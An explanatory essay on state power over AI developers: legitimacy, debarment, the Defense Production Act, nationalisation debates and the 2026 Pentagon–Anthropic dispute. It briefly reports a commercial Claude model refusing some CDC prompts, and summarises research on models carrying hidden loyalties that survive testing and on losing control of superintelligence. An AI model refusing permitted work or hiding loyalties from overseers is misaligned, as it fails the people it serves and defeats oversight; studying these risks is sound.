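# Government punishment of AI companies for their safety choices, and the argument for nationalising them

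## What a state can do to an AI developer, and what makes it legitimate

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They sell to governments, businesses and the public, and they decide for themselves what customers may do with their models, which requests the models will refuse, and which models to sell. In early 2026, a dispute arose in the United States over whether a government may punish a company for these decisions. The Department of Defense had declared Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on military use.

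An older dispute about ownership underlies that one. Nationalisation is the transfer of a company's ownership and control to the state, with or without compensation. Some writers also describe a soft nationalisation, in which the state controls a company's main decisions through contracts, orders, licences or shareholdings without owning all of it.

### Three kinds of safety choice

A developer can limit use by contract. For example, a company that sells a model to a police force might bar the force from using it to identify faces in a crowd. The model can still do the task, so the limit depends only on the buyer keeping its promise, and the two sides can quickly agree to change the terms.

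A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for nerve agent recipes. This is part of alignment, the work of shaping a model's goals and behaviour so that it acts as intended. Removing a trained refusal requires retraining the model, not just signing a document, and the retraining may change other behaviour too.

A government could also object to a developer's decision to release a model or to withhold it. In February 2019, for example, OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 but held back the largest version for fear of misuse, then published it that November.

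These differences affect what a state would have to do to get its way. Ordering a company to hand over a model as it stands, free of conditions, would remove a limit set by contract but not a refusal trained into the model. To remove the refusal, the state would have to make the company build a different product, which is a much greater demand.

### Customer, regulator, punisher, owner

A state can deal with an AI developer in four roles. As a customer, it buys or declines to buy. As a regulator, it sets rules for every company in the industry. As a punisher, it imposes a loss on a particular company because of something that company did. As an owner, it holds some or all of the company and makes decisions from within it. The US government has recently moved into ownership on a small scale outside AI. The law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts describes a federal plan to acquire 10% of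 Trilogy Metals, a minerals explorer.

A state has the most freedom when it acts as a customer. A ministry can refuse to buy software on terms it dislikes, though it doesn't have quite the same freedom as a private buyer. A federal appeals court wrote, in an opinion published by Justia, that companies have no right to contract with the United States on their own terms, but do have a right not to be "invalidly denied equal opportunity" to seek its contracts.

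A state can punish a company while claiming only to be choosing its suppliers. The leading American example is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc* (1986). A Wisconsin statute barred the state's purchasing agents from buying from any firm that had broken federal labour law three times in five years, and the bar lasted three years. Wisconsin barred Gould in 1982 over violations at divisions that were outside the state and that Gould no longer owned. It also stopped buying other firms' products if they contained Gould components.

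Wisconsin argued that it was only choosing how to spend its money, but the justices unanimously disagreed. They called the line between spending and regulating "a distinction without a difference" on these facts, because the statute plainly worked as an extra penalty for labour violations (full opinion on FindLaw). They added that private buyers may boycott whomever they like, but government holds a unique position of power and its conduct is subject to special restraints, whatever form it takes.

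*Gould* concerned a conflict between a state statute and federal labour law, so it does not settle what a federal department may do with its own budget. The justices also left room for some purchasing decisions that take labour conduct into account. The case is still useful for its method. The justices decided whether Wisconsin was acting as a regulator or a buyer by looking at how the measure operated and what the state conceded about its aim, rather than relying on the label "procurement".

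### The measures, from mild to severe

| Measure | What the state does | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a contract | Stops buying under one agreement | All its other customers, other agencies included |
| Barring a supplier from the state's own purchases | Keeps the company's products out of some or all of government | The private market, including firms that do government work |
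| Contractor ban | Orders companies doing government work not to use the products or, in its widest form, not to deal with the supplier at all | Customers and suppliers with no government business |
| Compelled supply | Makes the company accept and prioritise the state's orders | Ownership and payment, but not the power to say no |
| Forced withdrawal from the market | Orders a model off sale | The firm, its staff and its other models |
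| Seizure | Takes the property or the whole company | Compensation, if the law grants any |

The order is rough and follows loss of control more closely than loss of money. A measure that takes away less control can do more financial damage. Developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies that are themselves government contractors, so a contractor ban in its widest form could leave a developer unable to train or run anything, while a developer compelled to supply the government is at least paid.

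American law already has an ordinary procedure for barring a supplier, called debarment. Under *Subpart 9.4* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, agencies may debar only to protect the government, "not for purposes of punishment", and only for listed causes. These include convictions and other findings of specified offences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*. Instead of debarring a contractor, officials may accept an agreement that restricts its conduct. A supply chain risk designation is a separate formal finding that lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. The designation therefore covers the second measure in the table and part of the third.

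The main American law for compelling supply is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), to use this power the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption to the civilian market. It is not obvious how a finding of scarcity would apply to an AI model, since a company can copy the model at almost no cost, although the computing power to run it is scarce.

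The Act no longer allows the government to seize property. Congress let its requisition power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress also has to keep renewing the rest of the Act, which has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years.

A state can indirectly force a developer to withdraw a model. An export control directive restricts the transfer of a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. It does not formally restrict the home market, but a developer that cannot tell which of its users are foreign nationals may have to switch the model off for everybody.

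### Legality and legitimacy

A measure is legal if valid law permits it, which a court can settle. Legitimacy is the separate question of whether the state has the right to act as it does. In *Legitimacy*, Bagg and Knight (2014) put this question in its most general form: why is anyone allowed to tell anyone else what to do?

Legitimacy matters more for states than for other organisations because states can back their orders with force. In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Everyone else may use force only as far as the state allows. A company that ignores a customer's complaint loses a customer, but if it ignores a binding order from the state, it faces fines and eventually the police.

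Weber also asked why people obey, and gave three reasons: tradition, devotion to a leader, and belief that rules and the offices they create are valid. The last reason explains why people so readily accept "it was legal" as a full defence. Weber was describing what people believe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates this descriptive sense of legitimacy from a normative one, in which power is legitimate only if it is justified. The argument about AI developers is mostly about the normative sense, so a poll showing that voters liked a penalty would not settle it.

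A government action can be legal without being legitimate. Suppose a country has a statute that lets the transport minister exclude any supplier from public work "whenever the minister sees fit", with no hearing and no appeal. A small firm sells route-planning software to the bus service. Its founder writes a newspaper article against the minister's new bridge, and the next morning the minister excludes the firm and orders every bus contractor to delete the software. A judge finds that the statute allows this and dismisses the firm's claim. The exclusion is legal, but hardly anyone would call it legitimate. In the United States, the constitution would let the firm sue for retaliation, which is official punishment for protected speech, so some illegitimate uses of such a statute would also be illegal there.

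An action can also be unlawful but arguably legitimate. Suppose the software has a fault that sends buses across a closed railway crossing, and an official with no authority over software immediately orders it shut down. A court later rules the order unlawful. Many people would still think the state was right to step in. Others would disagree because they consider acting without authority illegitimate in itself.

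Legitimacy is also distinct from good policy. According to the same encyclopedia entry, the political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a state is just if the order it imposes promotes its citizens' freedom, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. A state can be one without the other. So a person may think a developer's safety limit is foolish and still believe the state has no right to wreck the company over it, or admire the limit and accept that the state can buy from another company.

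### Four questions to ask of any measure

Did the official have the power? What was the reason? Was there a fair procedure? Was the penalty larger than its purpose needed?

The question about power comes from the ideal of the rule of law. *The Rule of Law* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) summarises this ideal as requiring people in authority to act within established public norms and not on their own preferences. Many writers think officials should act only with express legal authority, whereas a private person may do whatever the law does not forbid. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight requirements for governing by rules: the rules should be general, public, prospective, coherent, clear, stable and practicable, and officials should act as the rules declare. The economist Friedrich Hayek wanted rules announced beforehand so that people could foresee "with fair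 certainty" how the authorities would use coercion, and plan around it. Under such rules, a developer drafting a contract limit or training a model to refuse requests could know what the state might do in response.

Fuller's demand for generality also makes a measure aimed at one named company suspect. The American constitutional tradition has long been hostile to bills of attainder, which are legislative acts directed at a single person or group. No government can work without particular orders, but the usual answer is that these should follow from open and fairly stable general rules. A defence ministry could also point out that Hayek was writing about peacetime and accepted that total mobilisation in war calls for a different kind of government. Fuller, too, thought some tasks suit "managerial direction" better than general rules, and buying weapons is arguably one of them. This reply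 works well for the ministry's own purchases, but it is much weaker when an order governs what other companies buy for themselves.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, Pettit holds that people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave is still not free, because everything depends on the master's continued goodwill. By the same reasoning, a developer that survives only while it stays in a minister's favour is under arbitrary power even before the state punishes it.

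Being arbitrary, in this sense, is different from being unjust or discretionary. The Federal Reserve has wide discretion over monetary policy, but it answers to publicly known goals and may use only certain means. Writers in this tradition disagree about what kind of control is enough. On a procedural view, power stops being arbitrary when effective and commonly known rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it. On a democratic view, the people affected must control it, directly or indirectly. If an elected government, with wide public support, punishes a company outside any settled rule, the penalty fails the procedural test but may come closer to passing the democratic one.

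Some conservatives object to asking about the state's reasons at all, at least in court. The Heritage Foundation's *Bad Intentions* cites *Fletcher v. Peck*, an 1810 case about a Georgia land law, in which Chief Justice John Marshall declined to judge a legal act by the personal motives behind it. The objection has some force, since motives are hard to prove and most official acts have several. But it concerns what judges should examine, and a citizen asking whether the state acted rightly can still consider its motives. Judges can also sometimes identify a law's purpose without knowing what officials were thinking, as in *Gould*, where the justices inferred it largely from the rigid way the statute worked.

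Ordinary people often mean procedure when they talk about the rule of law. The encyclopedia's list for anyone facing a serious penalty includes an impartial tribunal, a lawyer, the chance to confront witnesses and argue back, and a decision with reasons. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that such a list belongs beside Fuller's. American courts have applied the idea to suppliers. In a 1964 appeals court case, summarised in LexPlug's *Carmen Gonzalez v. Orville L. Freeman*, a federal agency had debarred a commodity trader by telegram while an investigation was still pending. The court held that an agency must first set up fair and uniform procedures, with notice of the charges, a chance to present evidence and cross-examine, and findings based on a record.

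The reason for a penalty also limits its size. If a power must serve a publicly known goal to avoid being arbitrary, then any part of a penalty that does not serve that goal is arbitrary. Likewise, under the debarment rule, an exclusion meant to protect the government should go no further than protection requires. A ministry that cannot accept a developer's contract limit can protect itself by ending the contract and buying from someone else. To justify a contractor ban, it would need to show a further danger, such as that the product might fail or be open to sabotage inside contractors' systems, and a disagreement over contract terms is not evidence of that.

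## 2024 and 2025: the expectation that the state would take over

In 2024 and 2025, writers on AI disagreed about how far the US government would take control of frontier developers. Some predicted a single government-led project, while others expected officials to tighten control gradually or doubted that a takeover was needed. They had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do knowledge work at least as well as people can, and superintelligence, which is far better than people at nearly every mental task. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the question of government control was mostly confined to AI safety circles, classified policy discussions and speculative scenarios until the Pentagon's confrontation with Anthropic brought it to public attention.

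### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, brought the idea to a wide audience with *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published on 4 June 2024. The essay forecast AGI by about 2027, and its case for a government project starts with the risk of theft.

A trained model is a large file of numbers, known as its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the chapter on security, Aschenbrenner argued that the unpublished technical methods behind the next generation of models were also a target for theft. He thought these could be worth a tenfold to hundredfold increase in computing power. Thousands of employees had access to them, with almost no background checks. Google DeepMind, which he considered perhaps the best defended of the labs, had published a scale of security levels and put itself at level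 0. By his reading, level 3 would hold off a state like North Korea, and level 4 would offer some chance against the most capable states.

Aschenbrenner saw two reasons why the companies would not fix their security alone. Security slows research, and a company that accepts a 10% slowdown loses ground to its competitors, even if the country would be better off if they all accepted it. Companies also lack some of the state's powers, such as threatening staff with prison for leaks. He cited an unnamed security expert who estimated that, even after a crash security effort by the companies, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought that only something close to a government project would bring the chance below 10%.

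In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner next argued from military power. He expected superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s, and thought a lead of months might decide a war. A chief executive who controlled the model would then control something like a nuclear arsenal. Democracies put their armies under elected governments, and courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have long kept those governments in check. He wrote that the labs' own governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to OpenAI, which reinstated Sam Altman within days of its board dismissing him in November 2023.

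He also argued that a single project would be safer, because competing startups might race through the most dangerous period and ordinary regulation would be too slow for a situation that changed every week. A single project with a clear lead could give up some of that lead to be more careful.

Aschenbrenner concluded that some form of government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and did not think literal nationalisation was necessary. The project might be a joint venture between the cloud companies, the labs and the government, which the labs would join more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). Congress would pay for it, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He presented this as a prediction, and he had limited faith in the officials who would carry it out.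 He noted that the American atomic bomb effort began with a committee that gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000. He was confident that startups would handle safety worse than a government project, but not that the government would handle it competently.

These premises support a weaker conclusion. The danger of theft is a reason for the government to help guard the weights, which it could do for several companies. The military premise is a reason for public control over military uses. Neither requires the labs to merge, so the case for a merger depends mostly on the race with China, for which Aschenbrenner wanted to pool the West's scientists and chips. Companies have begun to work on the security problem without a merger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort by more than 50 participants, including lab decision-makers and national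 security leaders, to draw up a roadmap for protecting models from hostile states. A roadmap suggests that there are options besides startup security and a government project, although it does not show that private companies can stop China.

Critics also disputed that military importance leads to state control. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* points out that every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet private firms developed and spread the technology, and the same is true of steel and computing. The government remained a customer, often not the largest. Aschenbrenner answered that AGI would be more like nuclear weapons than the internet. Much depends on whether one model could decide a war by itself or whether AI mostly makes everything else somewhat better, and in 2024 nobody could show which.

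In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) questioned the assumptions behind the 2027 date. *Against Aschenbrenner* objected that the forecast was "performative", meaning that describing a contest between nations as unavoidable makes it more likely. This objection has some support, since in November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. But according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought it into the mainstream, so the essay was probably not the only cause.

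### One project or several

The most careful reply came in December 2024 from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) asked whether merging Western AGI projects would be good, leaving aside whether it would happen. They looked at how a merger would affect AI races, the concentration of power and security.

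A merger would remove most of the racing between Western companies. Hadshar and Davidson thought the gain might be modest, since teams inside one project can still compete and regulation can restrain separate companies. Competition also has benefits, because rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and may build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

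A single project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling all the West's computing power should speed up American work and lengthen the American lead, which would make it easier to pause at a critical moment. But China might respond by merging its own efforts, or try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A single project would also probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to stop and check that the system was safe.

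It is also less clear than Aschenbrenner suggested that a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more valuable target and so attract heavier attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson concluded that a merger would be more likely to protect models from less capable thieves than from China, which has both the skill to steal the weights and the strongest reason to try.

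They were much more confident that a merger would concentrate power. It would remove the competitors best able to detect and expose wrongdoing, and it would tie the developer more closely to the government. It would also remove the commercial pressure to sell good models widely and cheaply, leaving everyone outside the project comparatively weaker. A well-designed project could have oversight bodies and let other companies sell its models. But these safeguards would be policies, and the project could drop them if it no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

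Their best guess was that centralisation would be bad on balance because of this concentration, though they called the overall question very unclear. That guess depends partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is under 10%, which is lower than many in the field would put it. Someone who thinks the danger is much larger could accept the rest of their analysis and still prefer a single project, provided it slowed the race.

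They also denied that a merger was inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, there is room for a second company. If one developer pulls far ahead, a government could make it sell older models to its rivals. Officials who want influence for national security reasons can get it through contracts and partnerships.

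### Soft nationalisation

*Soft Nationalization*, an August 2024 paper by Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, another AI research group, had already developed that last point. It argued that Washington would tighten its control step by step and would buy a company outright only as a last resort.

The objections to nationalising the labs were practical. The Manhattan Project was a government programme from early on, whereas by 2024 AI had attracted more than $1 trillion of private money. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion, and their AI labs were tightly integrated with the rest of the business. Taking the labs would provoke lawsuits and damage the industry whose lead over China the government wanted to protect, and officials could get most of what they wanted without doing so.

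Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen groups of measures, each running from mild to severe. For example, the government could place permanent liaison officers in a lab, then take seats on its board, and finally approve or appoint its executives. It could require reports on large training runs, then require licences for them, and at the extreme ban them. It could also hold a "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions. In one of their scenarios, set in 2029, a Chinese advance in autonomous drones leads Washington to demand board seats, security clearances for researchers and permits for advanced chips. The government buys the whole company only in a scenario set in 2035, in which a biotech startup's model makes it easy to design lethal viruses.

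The term is too broad, since it includes ordinary contracts and inspections, which most industries have without being called nationalised. It is more useful for the most severe measures in each group. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes one such measure. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials and services essential to national defence. By directing the necessary computing power to its own project, a government might in effect ban frontier training everywhere else without taking over any company.

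### Why a rival might attack the project

Aschenbrenner wanted a government project partly to protect the United States from China. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that such a project would more likely provoke an attack. Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

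Hendrycks and colleagues considered how China might respond if the United States announced a project to build superintelligence. China would be in danger along with everyone else if the Americans lost control of the system, and would face a rival that could dictate terms if they kept it. China's leaders would therefore have reason to stop the project without knowing which outcome was more likely. They could begin by spying, then have insiders or hackers secretly sabotage the training. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centres' cooling or power supply, and eventually use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

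The government could not easily hide or protect its project. A desert compound would be visible to satellites. Building underground would take three to five times as long and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Many of the best researchers are Chinese nationals, so the project would have to employ them or lose their expertise.

This argument also applies to a private company close to superintelligence, which would frighten Beijing for the same reasons. A declared national project adds a stated intention to dominate, which makes it harder for China to wait. The argument also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's remedy for theft. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that such a standoff is stable only while states can see into each other's projects and reach them. Security has to keep out terrorists but still let in foreign intelligence services. If the United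 States achieved the security against states that Aschenbrenner wanted, it would remove the threat that was supposed to keep both sides cautious, and China would have a reason to strike before the work was finished.

### Who would command it

Aschenbrenner trusted the state's chain of command because many people along it can refuse an illegal order. In April 2025, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that advanced AI could remove this protection. Someone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, but AI systems that could replace them might obey one person.

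The report describes three dangers. Leaders could have AI systems built that are openly loyal to them. Someone inside a developer, most likely an executive, could give the systems a hidden loyalty that survives testing and passes from each generation of models to the next. Or a few people could keep the most powerful models for their own use, and use them to plan, hack or design weapons. According to the report, none of this is possible with current systems. All three dangers apply to company executives as well as to presidents and generals.

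A single project would make each danger worse. Nobody outside the project would have the skill to check its models for hidden loyalties, and there would be no rival models of similar ability to monitor them. The armed forces would depend on one supplier, so one hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect every system they used. Forethought granted that a merger might reduce other risks by easing the race or improving security. It recommended avoiding a merger unless those benefits made it necessary, and preferred partnerships to nationalisation.

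This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because the institutions he relied on work through people who can refuse. It does not show that companies are safer, since a chief executive with an obedient AI workforce faces even fewer checks than a president, as Aschenbrenner himself had pointed out. But it is a reason to have more than one party able to refuse. Forethought therefore recommended that developers write limits on use into their government contracts, that contracts let both sides veto especially dangerous deployments, and that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers.

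### Railways, atomic energy and steel

The United States has taken over private industry before. In December 1917, eight months after the country entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways under a clause in the Army Appropriations Act of 1916 that let him take possession of transport systems in wartime. The owners kept their property throughout. In March 1918 Congress guaranteed the companies a payment based on their earnings over the previous three years, and they got their lines back in March 1920.

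The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian commission ownership of the country's fissile material and of nearly all the plants that could produce it, and strictly limited the sharing of nuclear information. Congress did not let private companies own nuclear reactors until 1954. Most talk of a Manhattan Project for AI draws on this precedent. It is an imperfect one because the government had paid for the atomic industry, so Congress was mostly keeping what the state already had, whereas a takeover of AI would mean taking it from shareholders.

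Congress had passed a law in both cases, but President Harry Truman tried to do without one. In April 1952, during the Korean War, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills a few hours before steelworkers were due to strike over pay and conditions. Sawyer told the company presidents to stay on as managers for the United States. The companies sued, and within eight weeks they won in the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

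Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, held that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute gave it to him, and in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed such seizures in labour disputes. His role as commander in chief did not give him the power either, because keeping factories running at home was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". Black added that Congress could authorise the taking of private property for public use. *Youngstown* therefore stops a president from nationalising an industry alone but does not rule out nationalisation authorised by Congress.

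Earlier presidents had often seized industrial plants without clear statutory authority. Justia's *Presidential Action in the Domain of Congress* reports eight such seizures in the First World War and eleven in the Second. Robert Jackson, as attorney general, had defended the first of those eleven by pointing to the president's combined powers. By 1952 he was a justice, and he voted against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. He wrote in his concurrence that advising a president had probably influenced his views more than the usual legal materials had.

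Lawyers now cite that concurrence more often than Black's opinion, according to the Constitutional Law Reporter (2014). It sorts presidential actions into three categories:

- The president acts with the express or implied authority of Congress. His power is then at its greatest.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The president has only his own powers, in a "zone of twilight" where Congress may share authority with him.
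- The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is then at its lowest, and he wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

Suppose a lab refuses to supply a model to the armed forces, the president orders the commerce secretary to seize its offices, computers and weights, and the lab sues. The government would first look for a statute that authorises this. The seizure clause in the Defense Production Act, which Truman's lawyers had dismissed as too slow for the crisis, has since expired. An older provision, in the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in the federal code and lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders. But it covers articles and materials that Congress has authorised to be procured exclusively for the armed forces, and a court might well doubt that a general-purpose model qualifies.

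If that failed, the government would argue for the second category, saying that Congress has never addressed the seizure of AI companies. The lab would argue for the third, pointing out that Congress let the Defense Production Act's seizure clause lapse but kept renewing the parts that compel companies to accept orders. Jackson had put the steel seizure in the third category partly because Congress had provided other ways to deal with the problem. The lab probably has the better argument, though Congress voted down a seizure power in 1947, and letting one expire is weaker evidence of what it wants.

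The president would be in a much stronger position if he left the company with its owners and used the Defense Production Act to order it to supply the model. If he could make the findings the Act requires, he would be in the first category. American law therefore gives a president good reason to prefer Cheng and Katzke's route to outright seizure.

### What nearly everyone assumed

Most of these writers expected the state to be at least as careful as the labs. Aschenbrenner said so outright, though he had doubts about the government's competence. Cheng and Katzke assumed it in their list of thirteen groups of measures, in which the government inspects, licenses, tests and restricts but never orders a developer to remove a safeguard. Forethought came closest to dropping the assumption, in a report that describes a hypothetical head of state who pressures suppliers to build military systems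 that obey him personally.

They also expected the labs to cooperate, or at least to bargain. Aschenbrenner wrote that most of his San Francisco friends found a government project obvious once they had considered it. Cheng and Katzke foresaw fierce legal resistance to a full takeover, but thought the government would avoid one for that reason. Forethought's proposal for limits in government contracts requires a developer willing to refuse and a government willing to accept the refusal. The report was optimistic about this because governments "cannot unilaterally alter terms of service" for the AI they buy. That is correct as a matter of contract, but a government has other ways to pressure a supplier that will not change its terms.

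## July 2025 to March 2026: the contract dispute and the designation

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude under Anthropic's written limits for more than a year before asking the company to remove them. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on other contractors' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts this history, most of which neither side disputes.

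Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts to Claude Gov or switch the model off, so it relied on the department to comply.

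While these limits were in force, the department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, agreed to offer Claude to all three branches.

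Government lawyers later cited only one problem from this period, and it was unrelated to the two limits. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

### The demand and the two exceptions

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted such terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

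Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for them over months of emails with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He set out his reasons publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work but objected to mass domestic surveillance, on the grounds that the law has not kept up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of a person's life, for the whole population. A promise to stay within the law would therefore still allow the mass surveillance that Anthropic feared.

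He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, mainly because he considered current models too unreliable. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the department had not taken up his offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. Better models could in time remove most of this objection, but would make the surveillance problem worse.

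The Pentagon objected to a seller having any say over lawful military operations. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not call it unsafe. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports a later statement in which the department said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command".

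The department had also said publicly that it did not intend to cross either line, according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*. On that account, the two sides disagreed about whether to make the assurance binding. Amodei answered the charge of interference by saying that the exceptions covered broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military. A limit agreed in advance is different from a veto in the middle of a battle, but a commander facing a case nobody had foreseen might still have to ask the company for a waiver.

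### Two disputed conversations

Michael said Anthropic had asked for exactly that. In a court declaration, he said the company's leaders told the department at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to one of the limits. A defence official told reporters that Michael had asked whether Claude could help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and that Amodei had replied that the department could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called the official's story false and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

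The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage limits. The accounts of the December meeting may differ less than they appear to. Anthropic could have meant an offer to waive a limit as flexibility, while officials took it as a demand that they ask permission.

The other conversation concerned a military operation in which the department had used Claude. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned this use in a comment to a software vendor. Press reports identified the operation as the January 2026 raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They identified the vendor as Palantir, a data analytics company that used Claude in its military software.

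The court record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, thought the operation wrong, or had some other concern. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. The government does not dispute that Amodei told the department before the 27 February deadline that the company had no objection to the use. The incident may help explain why officials grew suspicious, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would interfere with an operation.

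### The two threats

In mid-February a senior defence official told the news site Axios that removing Anthropic's tools would be painful and that the department would make the company "pay a price" for it, as quoted in Duffy's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If he refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. A Pentagon official told CNN that Hegseth would use the Act "regardless of if they want to or not", according to The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential to national security*.

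Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. The R Street Institute agreed that the two descriptions could not both be true. That claim is a little too strong, since a department can depend on a product while distrusting its maker, and may then want either to control the supply or to find another supplier.

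The two threats require legal findings that are hard to reconcile. To compel a company to accept a contract, the president must judge that the work is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. To designate a supplier, the secretary must find that excluding it is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth made both threats at the same meeting, in response to the same refusal, and offered to drop both if Anthropic signed. He seems to have chosen them for leverage, not because either finding had been made.

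### What the Defense Production Act could compel

In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explained how each of the Act's powers might apply. The government most often uses the Act to move its orders to the front of the queue. This would not have helped Hegseth, who already had Claude and objected only to its terms.

The Act also lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Officials used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War, but they have hardly used it since, and it is largely untested in court.

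If the government had ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without the two limits, it would have argued that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic would have replied that the limits were part of the service and that it did not sell Claude to anyone without them. The regulations let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought the argument was close but that the broad wording about conditions slightly favoured the government.

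An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The regulations normally let companies reject orders for things they do not supply, and the Act does not clearly authorise the government to make a company build something new. The government's best argument was that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

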